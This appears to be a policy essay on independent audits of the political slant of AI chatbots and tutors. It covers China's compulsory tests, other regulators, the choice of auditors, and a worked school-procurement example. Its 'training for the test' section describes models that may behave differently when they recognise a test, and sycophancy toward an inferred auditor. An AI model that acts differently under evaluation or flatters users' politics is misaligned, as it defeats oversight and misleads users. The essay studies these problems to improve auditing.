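A Chinese technical document from February 2024 sets out how companies must test whether their AI models meet the duty to uphold "core socialist values". It lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion of the state and damaging the country's image to discrimination and breaches of privacy. Each company must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31, with extra questions on the political risks. The company also needs a bank of questions the model should refuse and another of questions it should answer.

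| Type of question | Minimum number tested | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| General test questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Without the requirement in the last row, a company could pass by making its model refuse anything political. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so the model has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

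The company can run the assessment itself or hire someone else, but regulators then do their own testing. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba with batches of questions. The law also requires companies to explain the sources of their training data, their labelling rules and their algorithms if regulators ask. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed registration. A national standard based on the 2024 document took effect in November 2025.

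The test has a declared standard, minimum sample sizes and pass marks, which most Western audits of political slant lack. But it measures whether answers agree with the state's position. A model could pass with an account of Chinese politics that leaves out all serious criticism of the government, and might fail if it included that criticism.

### Regulators with narrower powers

Several other authorities have dealt with AI answers while enforcing laws written for different purposes. The Dutch data protection authority, which also coordinates algorithm supervision in the Netherlands, tested chatbots' voting advice with the same access as any member of the public, then warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice. European data protection law requires accuracy only for information about identifiable people. A politician could complain about a false statement about her own record, but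 not about a one-sided summary of her party's wage policy.

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, has come closer to the FTC's idea. In June 2025 it began investigating the Chinese company DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could make things up. It closed the case around the end of the year after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. But the case was about disclosing ordinary errors, which the FTC would exempt.

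Other competition cases concern the sources behind the answers. In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Google uses publishers' work in its AI summaries on unfair terms. In January 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority proposed letting publishers keep their content out of Google's AI Overviews without disappearing from ordinary search results. Such a rule could accidentally change the summaries' political slant, because if newspapers on one side opted out more often, the summaries would draw more heavily on the other side.

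Education authorities can act through schools. In England, the Education Act 1996 bars state-maintained schools from promoting partisan political views in lessons and requires balance when political issues come up. It is one of the few laws that set a standard of balance for what pupils hear. But the duty falls on the school, not on the company that supplies an AI tutor, and a head teacher can read only a tiny share of the tutor's answers.

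### Audits of frontier AI

Since 2025, American lawmakers and AI companies have also introduced checks on the most capable "frontier" models, mainly for safety. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, through means such as biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. A chatbot favouring the same party in every answer would not by itself meet that definition.

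Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 that could in theory go further. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord doesn't require any of these to include tests of political answers, and it isn't legally enforceable.

Anthropic and OpenAI also promised that month to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed this as part of a plan to control the pace of AI development, so the evaluators will presumably focus on dangerous capabilities. With enough access, they could also compare a model's political answers before and after post-training, which would help show where a slant came from. Outsiders can't make that comparison with most commercial models, because companies release only the finished version.

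## Should independent audits be required, and who should do them?

The case for compulsory audits by outsiders has five premises:

1. AI search tools and tutors carry values that their users did not choose.
2. Users can't easily detect those values.
3. A few suppliers reach a very large number of people.
4. Suppliers and governments have motives to steer the answers.
5. Audits can detect steering at an acceptable cost.

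The proposal is that the law, or whoever buys a system, should require an independent audit of its values. Newspapers and academics already run audits voluntarily, so anyone arguing for a requirement must also show that these audits leave an important gap. They seem to, because outsiders can't see how a company trained its model, they seldom keep repeating a test for long, and nobody appears to have published an audit of slant in a tutor as configured by a school.

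### How strong the premises are

Developers choose values for their systems, and Metaxa and Engler (2026) point out in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that companies have chosen different goals. Anthropic aims for even-handedness and OpenAI for objectivity, while Google at first restricted what Gemini would say about the 2024 elections in the United States and India. Users had no say in these choices, but they can unknowingly change a model's answers by mentioning their own politics. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, the share of the models' answers closer to Democrats' views fell by 28 to 62 percentage points when the person asking identified as a conservative Republican.

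There is also good evidence that many users don't notice when an AI is biased. Only 54% of people who talked to secretly biased chatbots in Fisher and colleagues' study noticed the bias. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) gave biased writing suggestions to people answering questions about social issues. Across two experiments with 2,582 people, participants' attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most were unaware of the bias. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that attitudes shifted even among people who ignored the suggestions, and that warnings before or after made no difference.

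Warnings did help in the chatbot experiments, perhaps because people can argue with a chatbot more easily than with a phrase that appears while they are deciding what to write. The premise holds best for omissions, which are harder to notice than opinionated language.

A few suppliers reach many people, since six in ten US adults read AI summaries. Fewer people use AI for politics. Metaxa and Engler cite a March 2026 poll in which 39% of Americans had used AI to understand politics "at least rarely", which could mean only once.

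AI suppliers have motives to bias their models' answers. Erikson notes that OpenAI is testing adverts in ChatGPT, which could one day include political ones. The best evidence that a supplier's politics affect its model's answers comes from Grok. An opinion piece in The New Republic recounts TechCrunch's finding that a newly launched version of Grok searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. Other accusations have weaker support. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, says there is evidence that executives deliberately bias their models. Its example is that Paul Graham, an investor, suggested to OpenAI's Sam Altman that the company bias its model towards "better policies", and Altman thanked him. Altman's thanks don't show that OpenAI acted on the suggestion.

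Audits can detect changes in a model's answers, but proving that someone intended to steer users takes documents or witnesses. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes a statistical method that looks for shifts in a model's answers to related prompts, without access to the model's internals. Metaxa and Engler's project, AI Watchman, puts the same questions to models every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion pills, it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer questions about abortion, which disappeared a week later. Neither method can show why an answer changed, but a school that wants a fair tutor doesn't need to prove intent.

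The cost is manageable if auditors are selective. Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times because answers vary. An auditor who asked six products the same 200 questions 20 times each week would collect about 1.25 million answers a year. At an assumed one cent per answer, they would cost about $12,500. Paying people to read every answer would cost far more, so auditors have to have people read only a sample or use AI graders, which have slants of their own.

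### Small effects and free choice

A sceptic could argue that auditing takes too much effort for the harm involved. GPT-4o's default history summaries shifted readers' views by a tenth of a point, and no experiment has yet shown that ordinary AI answers change a population's politics.

That is a good reason not to impose expensive audits on every small chatbot, but a weaker reason not to monitor the largest ones, because a system that does little harm now could change overnight. Researchers also can't go back and test last year's ChatGPT, so to find out later whether AI answers affected an election, they need someone to have recorded the answers at the time.

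Another reply is that people who dislike one chatbot can use another, but this works only if they know what they are choosing. Gab's Arya, whose answers in the Washington Post's test were often left-leaning only, shows that a product's marketing is a poor guide. The Manhattan Institute warns that if systems did have clearly different politics, people might choose the ones that reinforce their existing beliefs. Published audits would improve competition by making the differences between products clear, though they might also speed up this sorting by belief. Pupils also can't switch to another tutor if their school has bought only one.

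### Free speech

Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) calls the FTC's proposal "wildly unconstitutional", and a US law on chatbots' political answers would face the same objection. Supporters of audits can answer that measuring speech is different from restricting it, and that an academic who publishes a slant score is also exercising free speech.

But a legal duty to publish an audit could be unconstitutional. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the law probably forced companies to speak about controversial subjects. A compulsory report on a chatbot's political slant might be blocked for the same reason, and a law that required a particular score would be much more vulnerable. A duty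 to let outsiders test the product seems safer, since the company wouldn't have to say anything. The legal risk is lower still when a public body sets conditions for what it buys.

### Training for the test

Once a score matters, developers will train their models to improve it. OpenAI says it built its political bias evaluation to "track and improve objectivity". That is a sensible use of a test, but the company's score will improve even if the bias has only moved to something the test doesn't measure, such as which facts an answer leaves out.

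A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised laboratory emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during those tests. A language model could do something similar without anyone planning it. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* asked six models to describe the person behind a standard political questionnaire, and they named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of their replies, often because the questions were multiple choice.

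Auditors can make this harder by asking questions the way users do and keeping some of them secret. *IssueBench* (2025) shows how to produce enough questions. It takes 212 political issues from real chatbot conversations, words each in three ways, and combines them with 3,916 templates for writing requests. This produces 2,490,576 prompts, so an auditor could draw a new sample for each audit. A developer that trained its model to handle all of them fairly would have done roughly what the auditor wanted. The prompts only cover requests for writing help, though, so auditors would need a different set for tutors.

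### Working the refs

The most worrying objection is that politicians would use audits to push answers in their favour. A government that appoints the auditor can define neutrality to suit itself, as China's compulsory test shows. Democracies can reduce this risk by legally requiring that auditors get access to models, but leaving the standard and the questions to several independent bodies. If two of them disagree about a model, the public can at least compare their methods.

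However, politicians can influence AI companies by complaining, without controlling the auditor. The New Republic quotes Rich Bond, the Republican Party's chairman in 1992, who compared his party's complaints about the liberal media to sports coaches trying to "work the refs" in the hope of friendlier decisions later. The article argues that the same tactic worked on social media companies and is now working on AI companies. Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in 2025 after years of complaints about censorship, and in April that year it advertised that its new model, Llama 4, had a political lean comparable to Grok's.

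The timing is consistent with Meta giving in, but doesn't prove it. Most audits had found that chatbots leaned left, as The New Republic acknowledges, so correcting the lean could also have been an honest response to evidence. It is hard for outsiders to tell which it was. Both parties have used the tactic. In the 1960s, Democratic officials organised complaints against right-wing radio stations under the fairness doctrine, a rule that required American broadcasters to present contrasting views.

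Asking for an audit can itself put pressure on a company. *Joint Letter to AI Companies on Election* (2026), which the office of Representative Mike Lawler published in May, asked companies whether they had audited their models' answers about candidates, "including incumbent Members of Congress", and whether they would publish the results before November. It also asked how quickly they would review errors that candidates reported. The questions are reasonable, but incumbents have an obvious interest in how chatbots describe them.

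Audits don't create this pressure, and a credible independent report can help a company respond to an angry senator. But audits also give politicians findings to use against companies. The finding that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers gave only the left-leaning side spread much further than the fact that a 30-word limit helped produce it. Auditors can reduce this problem, though not eliminate it, by publishing their standard and analysis plan before testing and by giving politicians the results at the same time as everyone else.

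### Who could do the auditing?

The table compares seven possible auditors. The ratings are judgements, and individual organisations will differ.

| Auditor | Independence | Access | Competence | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None | Complete | High | Low |
| Regulator | From the company, but not always from the government | Can demand documents | Varies | Legal authority, but open to partisan suspicion |
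| Accredited private firm | Depends on who pays | Whatever the contract allows | High if specialised | Depends on who accredits it |
| University | Usually good, apart from company funding | Usually only the public product | High | Good, but some people distrust academics' politics |
| Journalists | Good | Only the public product | Uneven on statistics | Wide audience, uneven trust |
| School purchaser | Good until it has signed the contract | Can demand test accounts | Knows the curriculum, not the technology | Answers to parents and voters |
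| Citizen panel | High if chosen by lot | Only what others provide | Can judge fairness, can't run tests | High |

Universities can do this work on a large scale. MIT researchers studied 16 million chatbot answers about elections and want similar studies to become routine at every US election (Fortune, 2025). But legitimacy can be a problem even for careful academics. Metaxa and Engler doubt that political neutrality benefits the public, because they think misinformation is more common on the right. A conservative might accept their measurements but would probably not want them to set the standard.

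Private auditors need clearer rules. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems, found that over half of the documents it reviewed didn't specify who the auditor should be, and that more than 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals. An international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, now sets out who may certify a company's management of AI. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), the standard covers impartiality but not whether the auditor and the audited system share a "substrate" (such as the same underlying model), as they did in OpenAI's political bias evaluation.

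California has begun to regulate AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws. One creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, and the other, SB 813, covers independent verification organisations. SB 813 is voluntary and takes effect in January 2027. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from its sponsor's office, describes it as a law about safety risks. The registry could still help a school find an auditor that doesn't depend on the AI supplier.

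No candidate in the table is strong in every column, so it makes sense to divide the work. A regulator or a purchaser can secure access, a university or specialised firm can run the tests, and a panel of citizens can judge whether the answers are fair.

### Lessons from accounting, broadcasting and social media

Financial auditing shows what can happen when an auditor depends on the company it audits. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for providing it with other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding enormous debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors.

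*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar "auditor of auditors" for advanced AI, cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. The plan concerns safety and security, but these protections would suit a values audit equally well. However, values auditors would have no agreed rules for deciding what counts as a slant, like the detailed ones accountants use to decide what counts as a debt.

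Broadcasting rules show that a looser standard can work. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, requires "due impartiality" in news and in programmes on political controversies. "Due" means appropriate to the subject, so broadcasters needn't give every view equal time. Ofcom considers complaints after broadcast and doesn't approve scripts in advance, which limits its power to censor. Complaints would work less well for chatbots because users don't all see the same answer, so an auditor would have to sample answers to find problems.

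Researchers learned from their experience with social media companies not to rely on voluntary access. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political adverts through volunteers' browsers, much as the Princeton team later studied ChatGPT. In 2024 its parent company Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to track popular posts. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over research into hate speech on the platform, but a judge dismissed the case. Metaxa and Engler want legislators to protect auditors from such lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues would limit that protection to auditors who follow good practice, which would help keep out people who collect data for other purposes.

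### Lighter measures

Publishing system prompts is probably the best value, because it costs almost nothing. Change logs would help too, since *Playing with the dials of belief* points out that outsiders can see little of how suppliers choose an assistant's settings or how often they change them. With a log, AI Watchman's researchers could have checked whether OpenAI altered anything in the week when refusals on abortion rose. But a company could leave things out of its published prompts or logs unless someone checked them, and neither would reveal slant that came from training.

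Companies can also state the values they intend a system to have. Critics can then test the system against those values without needing an official definition of neutrality. The statement alone doesn't show whether the system's behavior matches it.

A label showing which way a system leans can do harm as well as good. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, even a milder version of the warning about party bias made ChatGPT's corrections 23% less effective. A general note that models can be biased and that companies try to fix this weakened the corrections significantly less. A party label on a history tutor might therefore lead some pupils to reject facts along with the slant.

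User controls, such as a button that asks for the other side, help people who already suspect something is missing. A control that let users pick their preferred politics would give them more choice but might also give them more flattery. Teaching people about AI may help a little. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, people who said they knew more about AI than most were less affected by the slant in some comparisons, though they may also have differed in other ways.

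A school could offer several AI tutors so that pupils see more than one account. This works only if the tutors differ, but products from different companies may run on the same model.

In March 2026, Brazil's electoral court took the much stricter step of banning chatbots from giving any voting advice. Erikson prefers independent audits, objecting that the ban removes a tool that could help people who find party manifestos hard to use.

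For AI search offered to the general public, the evidence supports a modest legal duty to publish system prompts and changes and to let qualified outsiders test the real product, without requiring a minimum score. The case for requiring one is much stronger when a public body buys an AI tutor that children have to use.

### A school authority buys a history tutor

Suppose a US school authority wants an AI tutor for its 14-year-olds' American history course. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, the UK government's September 2026 toolkit for managing AI risks in the public sector would let a buyer do its own assessment of the system. This school authority goes further and pays a university to test each bidder's product. The bidders pay nothing, so the university has no financial reason to please them.

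A group of history teachers and historians with different political views writes the standard, and the authority publishes it before inviting bids. The group sorts the questions into settled and contested, and counts any they can't agree on as contested. The table gives an example of each type of test, with illustrative numbers.

| Type | Number | Example | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled question | 60 | Did the southern states secede mainly to protect slavery? | Correct in at least 98% of runs |
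| Contested question | 100, on ten topics | Was the first federal minimum wage good for workers? | Average slant within 0.5 points of the textbook's |
| Essays to mark | 20 pairs | Two equally good essays, for and against the New Deal | Average marks within 2 points out of 100 |

The essays matter because a tutor that marks one side more harshly teaches pupils what to write, even if its own explanations are balanced.

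The university publishes 120 of the 200 test items as examples and keeps the other 80 secret. Using the secret items in the product leaves them in the supplier's logs, so the university replaces them before the next round. If a tutor does much better on the published items than on the secret ones, the supplier has probably trained it for the test.

The contract requires the supplier to provide ordinary pupil accounts, with the authority's course material and system prompt in place, so that the university can test the actual product. The university runs each item 20 times, which produces 4,000 answers. In half the runs, the invented pupil has mentioned something about home, such as a mother who is a union organiser or a father who owns a restaurant. The answers should not become more sympathetic to the parent's side.

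For each contested question, a panel of six people rates five of the tutor's answers and one passage from the approved textbook, from −3 (favours the left) to +3 (favours the right). Two of the six usually vote left, two vote right and two do neither. They don't know which text came from the tutor. Comparing the tutor's ratings with the textbook's largely cancels out the panel's own lean, but a slanted textbook would make a similarly slanted tutor look fair. At two minutes per rating, the work takes 120 hours, which several authorities could share.

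The panel can't notice when an answer omits facts they don't know, so two historians with opposing views also list what a fair answer should contain. For example, the 1938 law that created the federal minimum wage raised the pay of many badly paid workers, but it left out farm and domestic workers, many of whom were Black. In San Antonio, thousands of people who shelled pecans by hand lost their jobs as employers brought in machines. An answer that mentions only the pay rises would lose marks, even if every panel member liked it.

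A tutor passes if the 95% interval for its average gap from the textbook lies entirely within the limit of 0.5 points. Suppose the gap varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 1 point. Over 100 questions, the standard error is 0.1, so the interval extends about 0.2 points either way. A tutor that averages 0.2 points to the left of the textbook passes, because its interval runs from 0 to 0.4, but one that averages 0.4 doesn't, because its true gap could be as large as 0.6. The supplier can ask for a longer test to narrow the interval.

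An average across topics can also hide slants that cancel out, such as a left lean on labour history and a right lean on the Cold War, so the university reports each topic separately. The tutor fails if the average gap on any topic exceeds 1 point.

**Retesting after updates.** Brundage and colleagues say that audit findings should expire when the conditions behind them change. The supplier has to announce any change to the model or its instructions, and a new model needs a full retest before pupils use it. The university also asks the tutor 20 questions every week to catch unannounced changes. The contract lets the authority keep the old version or suspend the tutor until the new one passes.

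The supplier gets a week to point out factual mistakes in the report but can't stop its publication. Parents, teachers, journalists and politicians then receive the same report on the same day, with the scores for each topic and the tutor's full answers to the published questions. Only the university sees the secret questions for the next round. Pupils don't need a score, but their teachers could show them one of the tutor's worst answers and ask what it leaves out.
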